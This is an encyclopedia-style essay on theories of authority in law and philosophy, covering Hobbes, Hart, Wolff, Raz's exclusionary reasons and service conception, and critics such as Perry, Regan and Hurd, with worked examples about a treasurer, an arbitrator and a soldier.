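# Preemptive and Persuasive Authority in Law and Moral Philosophy

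## What it means to treat someone's word as authoritative

In philosophy and law, a person or institution has authority when their saying something gives others a reason to act on it or believe it. Parents, courts, army officers and doctors can all have some form of authority. Philosophers disagree about whether the people addressed should let an authority's word replace their own judgement, add it to their other reasons, or consider only the argument behind it. Judges face this question when they decide how much an earlier ruling or a foreign court's opinion should count, and political philosophers face it when they ask whether anyone has a duty to obey the state. It now also arises when an AI system has to interpret people's instructions.

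Suppose a charity's founding deed allows it to spend money on "equipment for schools". A school asks the charity to pay for a year's software licence, and the treasurer must decide whether a licence is equipment. He has doubts, because the school would own nothing at the end of the year and the founders probably had desks and microscopes in mind. He asks the charity's lawyer, who says that the licence counts because the deed is meant to supply what pupils need for their lessons, and a computer without software is no use to them.

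The treasurer might treat her answer as settling the matter. He then puts his doubts aside and pays, just as he would have refused if she had said no. Her opinion has *preemptive authority* for him because it replaces some of his own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Or he might give her answer *source-based weight*, counting it heavily because she is usually right about deeds, but still counting his doubts. Or he might be interested only in her argument about what pupils need, which would move him just as much in an anonymous letter. Her opinion then has *persuasive authority* in the strict sense, which means it counts only as strongly as the reasons behind it. Lawyers also use the phrase more broadly, for any source that a court may follow but need not.

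The treasurer may well pay whichever attitude he takes to her word, so the payment does not reveal his attitude. Two changes to the story would reveal it. If she had answered "yes" without giving an argument, a treasurer who lets her settle the question would still pay, one who gives her view weight would lean towards paying, and one who listens only to arguments would have no more reason to pay than before. Now suppose that she gave her argument, but that he rereads the deed that evening and his doubt about ownership comes back stronger. If he has let her settle the question, he sets the doubt aside, because it was part of what he had asked her to judge. Otherwise the doubt may change his mind.

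### Command and counsel

In *De Cive*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel by the reason for following each. A person follows counsel because of what is advised, but follows a command because the commander wills it. Following law is therefore a duty, while following counsel is a free choice. Hobbes thought it politically harmful to confuse the two, because people who do so suppose that monarchs must obey their counsellors, as though there were no point in taking advice without following it.

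Commands and counsel can both be phrased as imperatives, so grammar doesn't distinguish them. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a command as telling someone to do something "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", and counsel as telling someone to do something because it would benefit them. In his biblical examples, "Sell all thou hast" is counsel, because it comes with the promise of treasure in heaven. Telling the disciples to go into the village and fetch an ass is a command, because their only reason for going is that their master wants the animal. Hobbes added that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it, but that if that person covenants to follow it, the counsel turns into a command. On this account, a lawyer's opinion to a treasurer is counsel, and it would become something like a command if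 the treasurer had bound himself in advance to accept whatever the lawyer said.

A parent who orders a child to bed may be thinking only of the child, so Hobbes was wrong to infer that a commander always seeks his own benefit. Owens points out in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that *Leviathan*'s definition of a command does not separate commands from requests. A friend who asks for help with moving house also offers his asking as a reason. For Owens, commands differ from requests because the speaker intends to put the hearer under an obligation just by communicating that intention. A friend's request can create an obligation too, but it does so because of the friendship and the importance of what he asks.

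### Two properties of a command

In his 1982 essay "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons", translated into Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (1997), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built an account of legal authority on a sentence from Hobbes. He was arguing against Jeremy Bentham, who had explained law through the will of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. Hart thought Hobbes's sentence was a better starting point and drew two properties from it.

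A command is *peremptory*, meaning that the commander wants the hearer to be guided by the commander's will instead of deliberating about the merits. The word comes from Roman law, where it described procedural steps that barred further argument. Hart stressed that the commander does not offer his will as one reason among others, even the strongest, because a person finds the strongest reason by deliberating, and the command is meant to cut deliberation off. When a commander adds a threat, he supplies a fallback for hearers who have refused to take his word as peremptory. He does want these hearers to weigh the threat and find that it outweighs everything else.

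A command is also *content-independent*. The same officer can order a soldier to march, to halt or to paint a fence, and he means each order to be a reason for acting, although the actions have nothing in common. An ordinary reason depends on what the action does, as when someone shuts a window to keep out the cold. Hart saw both properties in promises as well. A person can promise any number of unrelated things, and once he has promised, he is no longer free to decide on the merits alone.

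Hart left content-independence rather vague. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* makes it more precise by varying the content of a command and its source separately. When a parent tells a child to go to bed, the child has a reason to do so. If the parent tells her to eat her peas instead, she has an equally weighty reason to do that. If a stranger tells her to go to bed, she has no such reason. So the source determines whether she has a reason and how much it weighs, while the content determines only what it is a reason to do. Frederick Schauer's *Authority and Authorities* (2008) calls this dependence on source the characteristic feature of authority.

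Hart discussed content-independence and the exclusion of other reasons together because commands have both properties, but one can occur without the other. Adams gives an example of a content-independent reason that excludes nothing. A cup that was a gift from someone dear gives its owner a reason to drink from it, whatever it holds. If it holds poison, she has a much stronger reason not to drink, and the gift doesn't stop her from acting on that reason. Similarly, a robber can attach his threat to any demand, but his victim still weighs the threat against other reasons and will give it less weight if she thinks the gun is a toy.

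Like the owner of the cup, the treasurer who gives the lawyer's view heavy weight treats it as a reason because she holds it, but he still weighs all the other reasons.

| How the treasurer takes the lawyer's view | Does it count because it is hers? | Do his own doubts still count? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| It settles the matter | Yes | No | Preemptive authority |
| It weighs heavily | Yes | Yes | Source-based weight |
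| Only her argument counts | No | Yes | Persuasive authority, in the strict sense |

The remaining combination, in which only her argument counts but his doubts do not, is hard to make sense of, because judging an argument means weighing it against the considerations on the other side.

The peremptory property has drawn the most doubt. Hafsteinn Þór Hauksson, in *A Few Words on Authority*, objects that legal rules do not stop people from deliberating. A reasonable citizen may think hard about whether to break a law, decide against it, and in doing so show the law the greatest respect. This objection counts against Hart if "peremptory" means that the hearer must not think about the merits at all. It has less force if the hearer may think what he likes but must not act on certain of his conclusions, as when the treasurer thinks about the ownership question but does not let it decide the payment.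 Joseph Raz, whose work Hart credited with showing him the importance of Hobbes's remark, defines an *exclusionary reason* in this way, as a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

### Authority over action and authority over belief

The lawyer tells the treasurer what the deed means but does not tell him to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judgement of a *theoretical authority*, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason for belief, whereas the directives of a *practical authority* are reasons for action. A directive is an order, rule or ruling that tells its subject, the person it addresses, what to do or how a question is settled. A court that rules on the deed has practical authority over the treasurer, as do the charity's trustees if they can instruct him to pay.

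The difference shows when the subject disagrees. If a court rules that a licence is not equipment, the treasurer can comply fully while still certain that the court is wrong. But he cannot in the same way accept the lawyer's expert opinion and still believe the opposite.

Hart nevertheless thought that his two properties carry over to experts, at least roughly. A person who believes something because a great scientist said it has not weighed the arguments for and against, and would have believed a different statement from the same scientist within her field. Hart conceded that nobody is obliged to believe the scientist, but her statement still replaces the listener's own inquiry. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead emphasizes the layman's freedom to take or leave an expert's advice. The two descriptions are compatible. The treasurer was free not to consult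 the lawyer and is free to disregard her advice, but if he relies on it because he cannot judge the point himself, it takes the place of his own judgment.

Following advice is different from obeying an order. Owens treats "doctor's orders" as a metaphor. A patient may have a duty to follow medical advice, perhaps because he owes it to his family to stay well, but the doctor did not create that duty by announcing it. Owens also thinks obedience shifts responsibility in a way that following advice does not. A soldier who confiscates a car on an officer's order can refer the angry owner to the officer. If so, a treasurer who pays on the trustees' instruction can refer complaints to the trustees, while one who pays on a lawyer's advice must answer for the payment himself.

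### Authority and power

A bank robber who orders a cashier to hand over the money gets his way by threat, without any authority. As Owens notes, he feels no need to present himself as entitled to the cash. Hart held that authority begins where people generally recognise someone's words as content-independent and peremptory reasons. Their motives can vary. Some think the orders serve everyone's interest, others follow tradition or want to please, and a few would rather not work out each time whether disobedience is worth the risk of punishment.

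A person has authority in fact when others treat her word as authoritative. *Legitimate* authority is a right to have others treat one's word that way, and Schauer warns against confusing the two. Hart made a similar point about experts. Someone who says that a person *is* a scientific authority is committed to the view that she has superior knowledge, but someone who says only that people *regard* her as one is not.

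Legal philosophers disagree about whether officials must at least believe in the legitimacy of the law they apply. Hart thought not, since a judge may enforce statutes simply because he swore to do so on taking office. Hauksson finds it hard to imagine a stable legal system whose officials had no moral reason for their attitude to the law, and argues that if only social pressure or fear held them, Hart's theory would again reduce law to a gunman's threats. Keeping an oath is arguably itself a moral reason, so Hart's example answers the narrow claim that judges must believe the legislature is legitimate, but not Hauksson's broader claim about moral reasons.

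### Wolff's challenge

Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an extract from his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, denied that legitimate authority is possible. *Supporting Wolff's Anarchism* (2012), a course paper on the argument, explains that he starts by defining legitimate authority as a right to command. This differs from power, which makes people comply through threats, and from persuasive argument, which convinces them to comply. If the state has a right to command, its citizens have an obligation to obey. But Wolff held that "the primary obligation of man is autonomy, the refusal to be ruled", a sentence that Vallicella, in *Notes on Anarchism III*, places at the centre of the conflict. Nobody can meet both obligations. Wolff would not give up autonomy, so he concluded that the idea of a legitimate state is empty.

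Wolff's claim is stronger than ordinary scepticism about governments because he objects to the very notion of justified authority. No improvement in a government would answer that objection. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts this position with that of theorists who find the arguments offered so far for a general duty to obey the law unconvincing. Those theorists could change their minds if a better argument came along.

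According to Adams, anarchists resist authority partly because of its content-independence. They cannot see how an autonomous person could be justified in ignoring the character of an action and relying instead on an outside fact about someone else's fallible will. This objection does not apply to persuasion, since a treasurer who pays because the lawyer's argument convinced him has followed his own judgement. It probably doesn't apply either when he gives weight to an expert's word because of its source, since he can assess her record as evidence and still makes the final decision. It is less clear that he could give weight to a bare command on the same terms, since a command may be evidence only of what the commander wants. Wolff's objection applies most strongly to a treasurer who lets someone else's word settle the question.

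McMyler argues in *Theoretical Anarchism* (2014) that someone who defers to another person only about a matter of belief needs further argument to show that this is no concern of the anarchist's. On his account, most epistemologists already assume that nobody has authority over belief in the robust sense in which rulers claim authority over action. Unless someone can point to a relevant difference between belief and action, he argues, we should either accept anarchism about both or reject it about both.

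Vallicella lists three ways out of Wolff's conflict: deny that the state has authority, deny that people are obliged to be autonomous, or deny that the two contradict each other. Wolff took the first. Raz, as Gur reads him, takes the third. Raz accepts the moral standing that Wolff gives to autonomy and argues that a person can let a directive replace some of her own reasons without compromising her autonomy.

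## Raz's case for letting a directive replace one's own reasons

Raz's reply to Wolff depends on an account of practical reasoning that he worked out before he had a theory of the state. *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) explains how one reason can replace another without outweighing it. Finnis recounts in *Joseph Raz* (2025) that Raz began *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) after Oxford University Press suggested in 1980 that he write on political theory. That book argues that legitimate authorities give their subjects reasons that replace others in this way.

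### Reasons for not acting on a reason

People usually weigh conflicting reasons against each other. A woman choosing between two flats compares the rents, the journeys to work and the noise, and takes the flat with more in its favour. Raz calls considerations like these *first-order reasons*. As Perry (1989) explains in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, they come directly from interests, desires or morality, and someone who weighs them decides "on the balance of reasons".

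Raz thought that people also use *second-order reasons*, which are reasons to act on some other reason or to refrain from acting on it. He said little about reasons to act on a reason. Perry notes that Raz's theories rely mostly on reasons to refrain, which are called exclusionary reasons.

In one of Raz's examples, Ann hears late one evening of an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She has had a hard day and doesn't trust herself to judge such a complicated offer, so she turns it down. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on whatever she would conclude about the investment that night, but it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

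Another example is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. If he chooses an expensive school, he will have to keep his job, which he would like to leave to write a book. That would ordinarily count against the school, but because of his promise he leaves it out of the decision.

On Raz's account, Colin's promise excludes his wish to write from consideration, however strong that wish is. If the promise merely outweighed the wish, a large enough advance from a publisher would change his decision, but on Raz's account the size of the advance makes no difference. Perry describes Raz as holding that an exclusionary reason always prevails over a first-order reason within its scope, just because it belongs to a higher order.

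### The soldier and the van

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy admits that the friend may have a case but says it doesn't matter, because orders are orders and a soldier should obey them even when they are wrong.

In Raz's account, Jeremy thinks that because of the order, the decision is not his to make, so he should not act on his own view of the merits, even if it is right. Someone who thinks that all practical reasoning is weighing would say instead that Jeremy treats the order as a very heavy reason. Raz replies that a soldier who was weighing the order would have to find out how good his friend's reasons were, if only to make sure that the order was heavier, and Jeremy doesn't try to find out.

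Raz also considers how an officer would react to a soldier who disobeyed but was right about the balance of reasons. He expects the officer to have conflicting feelings, conceding that the soldier did the right thing on the merits but still thinking he did wrong by ignoring the order. If weighing were the only way to reason, a soldier who weighed everything correctly would have given his officer nothing to criticise. Raz concludes that the officer is assessing the soldier by two incompatible standards. The officer's reaction is weaker evidence than Jeremy's own view of his situation, because an officer who regarded orders merely as weighty reasons could also be glad of the result and worried about having a soldier who trusts himself so readily.

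The order gives Jeremy both a first-order reason to take the van and an exclusionary reason not to act on his friend's objections. Raz calls this combination a *protected reason*. Without the first-order reason, Jeremy would have grounds for ignoring the objections but none for taking the van. Raz gives a similar account of promises, decisions and advice. He defines a rule as a general exclusionary reason that is also a first-order reason to do what the rule requires.

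None of this yet shows that Jeremy reasons well. As Perry points out, Raz wants to establish that exclusionary reasons can be *valid*, so that people are sometimes justified in acting on them. Raz begins with rules that people make for themselves. A man who never answers an angry letter on the day it arrives, for example, will occasionally delay a reply he should have sent at once, but he avoids many bad replies and doesn't have to decide each time whether he is calm enough. He would lose both benefits if he reopened the question with every letter. Raz argues that if a person can rationally exclude reasons because of a rule he made for himself, he can also rationally exclude them because of what someone else tells him to do. Accepting another person's directives in this way means treating her as a practical authority.

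### The arbitrator and the three theses

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz introduces his theory of authority with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by his decision. Suppose they are a landlord and a tenant who disagree about who should pay a £1,200 bill for a new boiler. The landlord has a reason to pay because the old boiler was near the end of its life, but the tenant also has one because she ignored a leak for months. The arbitrator hears all this and rules that the tenant owes £600.

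According to Raz, the arbitrator should base his ruling on the boiler's age and the leak, which bore on who ought to pay before anyone consulted him. Raz calls these *dependent reasons*. The ruling also replaces those reasons. The tenant now owes £600 because the arbitrator said so, and neither party can go back to arguing about the leak. If they could, they would have gained nothing by going to him.

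He generalises from the example in three theses. According to the *dependence thesis*, which Kirby (2017) quotes in *The Service Conception*, authorities should base all their directives on reasons that "already independently apply to the subjects of the directives" and are relevant to what the subjects do in the circumstances the directives cover. Some authorities fail to meet this standard, such as an arbitrator who finds for the landlord because they play golf together. The thesis allows directives that go against their subjects' interests. Soldiers have reason to defend their country, so an officer's order can reflect their reasons and still be very bad for them.

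The *normal justification thesis* is a test of whether an authority is legitimate. The normal way to show that someone has authority over a subject is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by treating that person's directives as binding and doing his best to obey them than by working from those reasons himself. These reasons do not include the directives themselves. Otherwise every ruler would pass the test, since obeying a directive is complying with it. Raz says "normal" because he allows for exceptions. Kirby describes marginal cases in which the value of people's consent or respect can be enough to legitimize a regime that would otherwise just fall short.

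The *preemption thesis* holds that when an authority requires an action, subjects should treat the requirement as a reason to perform it that is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but "should exclude and take the place of some of them" (Himma, 2007, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*).

Raz calls the whole account the *service conception* because on this view authorities mediate between people and the reasons that already apply to them. A legitimate authority creates new duties to help its subjects do what they had reason to do anyway.

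### The double-counting argument

Many people who doubt the preemption thesis could accept that authorities should attend to their subjects' reasons, and that an authority is legitimate when it helps its subjects act on those reasons. Raz argues that anyone who accepts both claims should also accept preemption. The boiler case illustrates his argument.

1. The arbitrator bases his ruling on the boiler's age and the leak, as the dependence thesis requires.
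2. The parties should follow the ruling because they will probably get closer to what the boiler's age and the leak require by following it than by working the answer out themselves. This is the normal justification thesis.
3. The ruling therefore has no separate force to add to that of the boiler's age and the leak. It matters because it sums them up.
4. A party who weighs the ruling together with the boiler's age counts the age twice, once directly and once as part of the ruling.
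5. To avoid counting anything twice, the parties must rely either on the ruling or on the reasons behind it. If they rely on the reasons behind it, they are back to judging for themselves, which they do less well. So they should rely on the ruling.

Suppose the arbitrator would have charged the tenant the whole £1,200 for ignoring the leak, but halved it because the boiler was old. The tenant starts from his figure of £600 and halves it again, to £300, because the boiler was old. The landlord also starts from £600, but raises her share to £900 because she ignored the leak. Both believe they have given the ruling great weight, but each has double-counted the reason that favours their own side, and they again have a dispute that needs an arbitrator.

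This is a good argument against a tenant who adds the full weight of the boiler's age to a ruling that already includes it. It does not apply to a more careful tenant, who asks only whether the arbitrator gave the boiler's age too little weight and corrects for the difference, because she counts nothing twice. To show that she should also leave the ruling alone, Raz would have to show that her corrections would do more harm than good, which depends on how accurate she and the arbitrator are. The normal justification thesis does not show this, because it compares accepting directives as binding with following one's reasons directly, and the careful tenant does neither.

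The argument also assumes that the arbitrator has done his job. If he never heard about the leak, a landlord who brings it up afterwards counts it only once. Raz allows the parties to challenge a ruling when important new evidence turns up, or when the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, but not merely because the arbitrator misjudged the evidence. He thinks authorities would be pointless if their directives bound people only when correct, since subjects would have to work out the right answer before they knew whether to obey.

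### What preemption leaves to the subject

A subject may disagree with a preemptive directive even while obeying it. Perry stresses that Raz does not require a complete "surrender of judgment", so a tenant ordered to pay £600 can pay it and still tell her friends that she owed nothing.

An exclusionary reason is also limited in scope. Colin's promise excludes his wish to write a book, but he must still consider whether his son would be happy at the school. Similarly, the arbitrator's ruling excludes the tenant's reasons about who should bear the cost of the boiler. But if her child falls ill on the day payment is due and she needs the money for treatment, the ruling doesn't exclude that reason, because the parties never asked the arbitrator about it. She has to weigh it against her duty to pay, and may decide to pay late. Perry adds that an authority can be limited in the reasons it may use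 as well as in the actions it may regulate. A licensing board might have authority to refuse a bar its licence because of noise, but not because the board members disapprove of drinking.

Authority also varies by person and by matter, because the normal justification thesis compares an authority with a particular subject on a particular matter. In Raz's examples, a pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, and a villager who has lived all his life beside a river may not be subject to its authority on how to look after that river. Both may be subject to its authority on other matters. Raz thinks a government's authority over most people is narrower than the unlimited authority it claims.

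This result is uncomfortable for governments, which address their laws to everyone and don't exempt people who know better. But it follows from Raz's test, and he accepts it. In his view, the pharmacologist may still have other reasons to obey the drug laws, such as the bad example she would set by breaking them, but these would be ordinary reasons for her to weigh.

### How an authority can do better than its subjects

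Raz gives several reasons why a subject might do better by following an authority. The most obvious is that the authority may know more. A food inspector can test for bacteria that a cook can't see, so the cook will probably serve safer food by following the inspector's instructions than by judging the food by its smell.

An authority with no more knowledge than its subjects may still be less biased or weak-willed. The arbitrator may know less about boilers than either party, but he doesn't stand to gain or lose £600. An authority may also save people effort. A volunteer in a mountain rescue team might plan a search as well as the leader does if given an hour with the map, but the team doesn't have time for every member to do that.

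Coordination is a different ground for authority, because the authority need not judge anything better than its subjects do. Every driver has a reason to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, but before there is a rule or custom, nobody has a reason to prefer the left. If a legislature picks the left and drivers comply, they avoid collisions, as they already had reason to do. A driver who would have picked the right can keep that opinion but must not act on it. The legislature can coordinate drivers only if most people heed it, so a traffic expert nobody has heard of can't coordinate them.

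According to Perry, Raz also has in mind situations with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. For example, when fishing boats share a declining stock, each crew gains by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if every crew does so. An authority that sets a quota must also change the situation so that each crew can rely on the others, for example by inspecting catches and fining cheats. Otherwise, a crew that keeps to the quota while the others cheat gives up fish without saving the stock.

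These grounds do not all apply to the same people. Greater knowledge gives an authority power only over those who know less, so the pharmacologist can be exempt from it. But on the roads she needs a common rule as much as anyone does, and knowing more about traffic than the legislators would not exempt her. Coordination is therefore a firmer basis than expertise for laws that apply to everyone, but it justifies them only where people need to act together and while they are prepared to follow the same authority.

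### What Raz changed in 2006

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz modified parts of the service conception, including the wording of the normal justification thesis, and defended the rest. In Kirby's summary, the test is now whether the subject would better *conform* to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she intended to be guided by the authority's directives than if she did not. A person conforms to a reason when she does what it supports, and complies with it when she also acts because of it. A tenant who pays £600 only because the arbitrator told her to conforms to the reasons about the boiler but does not comply with them. Since an exclusionary reason is supposed to stop people from acting on some of the underlying reasons, conformity better describes what authority improves.

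Raz now pairs the thesis with an independence condition, which protects matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly. He also clarified that a directive excludes only reasons against doing what the authority requires, so a subject may still rely on reasons *for* doing it. This fits the soldier, who can obey the order and also think that the army needs the van, but it fits the double-counting argument less well. A tenant who pays partly because of the ruling and partly because she ignored the leak counts the leak twice. Usually this does no harm, because the reasons on the other side of the boiler dispute no longer count. But it could lead her to overestimate her reasons for paying on time when she weighs the payment against something outside the ruling's scope, such as her child's illness. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, admires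 Raz's idea that legal norms give people protected reasons, but he too has doubts about which reasons they exclude.

The largest addition is a requirement that subjects be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Raz reasons that people use authority to conform better to reason, and that they can do this reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what the directives are. If they can't tell a legitimate authority from an impostor, following one helps them only by luck. He concludes that "to exist authorities must be knowable". A subject need not have investigated, but an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would have to give her the answer. Placani (2021) doubts that subjects can feasibly meet this requirement.

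An article in the *Minnesota Law Review* describes a common moderate criticism of Raz's theory, that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the ruled. The normal justification thesis doesn't guarantee such a bond. If a foreign government judged better than one's own, the thesis alone would seem to favour obeying the foreign government. Raz considers whether the bond could come from consent or consist in people's identification with their community. According to Kirby, Raz gives consent and respect for an authority only a very limited role, and they can't in general justify an authority that fails the tests of the service conception.

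### Raz's answer to Wolff

In his essay "Legitimate Authority" (1979), Raz accepts a principle close to Wolff's. As Kirby reports it, reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to follow one's own judgement about what to do, "all things considered". Raz calls this a principle of rationality, not morality. He denies that it rules out authority, because "all things considered" includes second-order reasons. Jeremy stops acting on his view of whether the army should take the van, but he still acts on his view of what he should do, given that he is a soldier with an order.

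On this reading, Wolff wrongly assumed that autonomous people decide every question on its own merits. Raz calls this an "unargued-for misconception" and says that people can exercise autonomy wisely by recognising that they would do best to follow an authority on certain matters. In 2006 he compared following authority to keeping promises, taking advice and using technical devices. A walker who follows a compass against her own sense of direction has still relied on her own judgement, because she judged the compass more reliable.

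Perry considers this an effective rebuttal of the anarchist claim that legitimate authority is necessarily incompatible with rationality. But it shows only that a directive *could* be a valid exclusionary reason, and hence that the idea of a legitimate state is not empty, contrary to Wolff's view. Whether any actual state has authority over a given person still depends on whether she does better by following its directives. Wolff might also reply that the comparison with a compass misses what troubled him, since a walker who trusts a compass does not submit to anyone's will.

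Kirby sees a difficulty in Raz's answer. The walker keeps her self-reliance because she herself judges that the compass is reliable. Similarly, a subject acts on her own judgement in obeying the state only if she believes that the state is a legitimate authority. Yet people can conform to good reasons without that belief, for instance because they fear punishment. To make sense of the 2006 requirement, Kirby suggests that Raz values authority for letting people *judge* how to improve their conformity to reasons, not merely for improving that conformity. On this reading, the subject's belief is a condition of legitimate authority.

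Raz, however, defends a form of perfectionism, on which governments may act on true beliefs about what makes a life good, and he discusses what such a government owes to citizens whose beliefs about the good are false. Kirby argues that the service conception supports this perfectionism only if authority does not depend on the subject's believing in it. He concludes that Raz must choose whether authority requires that belief. If it does, a citizen who wrongly rejects a good government is outside its authority. If it does not, the government can have authority over someone who has thought carefully and judged that it has none, and Raz cannot answer Wolff in her case by appealing to her own judgement.

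## The case for weighing a directive against other reasons

Raz's reply to Wolff depends on exclusionary reasons. In the years after *The Morality of Freedom*, several legal philosophers argued that a directive can matter a great deal without excluding any other reasons, though they disagreed about what it does instead.

### Directives as evidence

A driver who sees that her fuel gauge is near zero stops for petrol because the tank is almost empty. The gauge is only her evidence for that. Donald Regan, an American legal philosopher, took a similar view of authority in *Authority and Value* (1989). On his account, a good authority's directives indicate what the balance of reasons requires. They give a subject reason to believe that she ought to do something, but they are not themselves further reasons for doing it.

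Regan's view avoids double counting without excluding anything. If the driver also remembers how far she has gone since she last filled up, she can combine these two pieces of evidence about one tank into a single estimate. The treasurer can combine the lawyer's opinion with his own reading of the deed in the same way. But a driver who ignores a reliable gauge is foolish, not disobedient, and Regan accepted a similar result for authority. Perry reports that Regan thought Raz's account broadly correct but argued that it cannot show that subjects have a duty to obey even a legitimate authority.

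Hurd reached a similar conclusion about law in *Challenging Authority* in 1991. She begins with a driver waiting at a red light on a deserted road at two in the morning, and asks why the driver doesn't treat the light as bad advice and drive on. She answers that the light seems to be a command, whereas advice is only evidence of reasons that people already have. Someone who takes an umbrella on a reliable forecaster's advice still takes it because of the rain. A request does add a reason, but the hearer may weigh it against the others and refuse.

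Hurd thinks that nobody can have the authority to issue commands that exclude other reasons. Rationality requires people to act on the balance of reasons available to them, and a command would require them to act against that balance as they see it. Treating laws as requests would avoid this contradiction, and Hurd considers whether gratitude, reciprocity or consent would give citizens reason to comply with them. She concludes that this approach cannot explain distinctively legal obligations. On her view, laws have at most the authority of a good adviser, and legal obligation as traditionally understood is an illusion. The red light is then evidence that stopping is usually safer, but at two in the morning the driver can see that the road is empty, so the light adds little to what she already knows.

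Raz answers the point about rationality by counting second-order reasons among the reasons a rational person acts on. He can also point to the arbitrator's role in settling disputes. If the tenant knows far more about boilers than the arbitrator does, his ruling is useless to her as advice. But if she may therefore ignore it, the dispute remains unsettled, although she and the landlord went to him to settle it. Hurd could reply that the tenant must comply because she agreed to accept the ruling, not because the ruling itself binds her. That reply works for arbitration but less well for courts, because most defendants never agreed to obey them.

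### Two kinds of exclusionary reason

Perry, a friendlier critic, considers Raz's analysis of authority essentially sound but thinks Raz conflates two kinds of exclusionary reason. To separate them, he introduces the *objective balance of reasons*, which is what someone would conclude if she knew all the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning.

An *objective* exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on some reason that belongs to this balance. Perry's example is a promise. Colin's promise to his wife excludes his wish to write a book even if he has judged the strength of that wish correctly, so it changes what he ought to do. (Perry suspects that this idea may be incoherent, since a reason that a promise has removed from the balance is no longer there to exclude.)

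A *subjective* exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on one's own present judgement of what the objective reasons require. It doesn't change what a person ought to do, only how she should go about doing it. Perry argues that directives, as Raz analyses them, are reasons of this kind. If the licence is equipment, then even before the treasurer spoke to the lawyer, the deed allowed him to pay for it. Her word is a means of getting the answer right. He sets his doubts aside, but they still affect what he does, because she took them into account for him.

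Perry compares a directive with a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain. Someone who knew whether it would rain would decide on that basis whether to take an umbrella. The 20 per cent chance matters only to someone who doesn't know, and she will probably give it less weight than she would give to certain rain. Perry calls the chance a surrogate reason, and thinks a directive is usually a surrogate in the same sense. He makes an exception for directives that change the situation itself, such as those that solve a prisoner's dilemma.

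A person who follows an authority is using one of several strategies for acting under uncertainty. A criminal court uses another when it acquits someone who is probably guilty. The judges know they may be mistaken and think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty, so they require more evidence to convict someone than to believe that person guilty. Perry sees exclusion as only one such strategy, and he describes two others in which the person still considers the merits.

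### Changing a reason's weight or setting a threshold

A *reweighting reason* is a reason to give another reason more or less weight than one otherwise would. Suppose the treasurer scores the case for paying at 4 and his doubts at 6, so on his own judgment he would refuse. But he knows that he tends to read deeds too narrowly, so when the lawyer disagrees with him, he halves the weight of his doubts to 3 and pays. If he then finds minutes in which the founders discussed only things that schools would own, his doubts might rise to 10. He would halve them to 5 and refuse. On Perry's definition, exclusion is the special case in which he gives his doubts zero weight, so no discovery about the founders would change his decision.

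An *epistemically-bounded reason* requires a person to defer completely until she reaches a certain level of confidence that the other person is wrong. Perry calls this level the *epistemic threshold*. Suppose the treasurer decides to follow the lawyer unless he is 90 per cent sure that she has made a mistake. The minutes leave him 70 per cent sure, so he gives his doubts no weight and pays. If he then finds that the deed defines equipment as "articles which the school shall own", he passes the threshold and acts on his own view.

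Raz considered and rejected the reweighting kind of partial deference. He argued that, within the limits of someone's authority, people do best by deferring to her completely. Perry says this is "not absolutely obvious" but accepts it for the sake of argument.

Raz was more open to a threshold. He allowed that an authority could still do its job if its directives did not bind when they were clearly wrong, though he declined to say whether real authorities are limited in this way. Perry sees no reason to require certainty. If the lawyer is only slightly better than the treasurer at reading deeds and is sometimes careless, the treasurer may do best to overrule her whenever he is fairly sure she is wrong. If checking her work takes him days, a higher threshold makes more sense. Under the normal justification thesis, the right threshold could therefore differ between people and subjects.

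Raz could describe a threshold as just another limit on when a directive excludes other reasons, since the treasurer's doubts have no weight below it. Perry admits that this is partly a question of definition, but he points out that Raz introduced exclusionary reasons to let people act without considering the merits. A treasurer with a threshold must consider them at least enough to know how confident he is. This is a good reply when the threshold is low. When it is very high, the treasurer can ignore the merits until he happens to notice a mistake, so he hardly differs from someone who follows Raz.

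Perry finds thresholds in many institutions. Legislatures set up specialist tribunals because tribunal members know more than judges about matters such as labour disputes. Courts used to decide for themselves whether a tribunal had stayed within its jurisdiction and leave everything else to the tribunal, but they could not draw the line between the two without being arbitrary. By the 1980s, courts in the United States and Canada often asked instead whether the tribunal's decision was reasonable. Perry argues that a judge who calls a decision wrong but reasonable can only mean that she thinks it mistaken but sees a real possibility that the tribunal is right. University committees that hear tenure appeals sometimes reason the same way and reverse a decision only if it was manifestly wrong.

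### How common-law judges treat precedent

Raz thinks that the rules of the common law, which judges have built up by deciding cases, exclude other reasons just as statutes do. Judges can revise common-law rules more easily, but in his view a court may overrule a precedent only for certain kinds of reason, such as injustice or a conflict with the court's understanding of that area of law, and not merely because another rule would be better on balance.

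Perry argues against this with a thought experiment. A society's only judge has no statutes or precedents to apply and decides each dispute as she thinks best. She is fallible and sometimes changes her mind, so people can't predict her decisions well enough to plan their lives. She could make herself predictable by treating every past ruling as binding, but then she would have to repeat rulings she was certain were wrong. Perry thinks she would do better to give her past rulings extra weight, or to follow them unless she became confident enough that they were mistaken.

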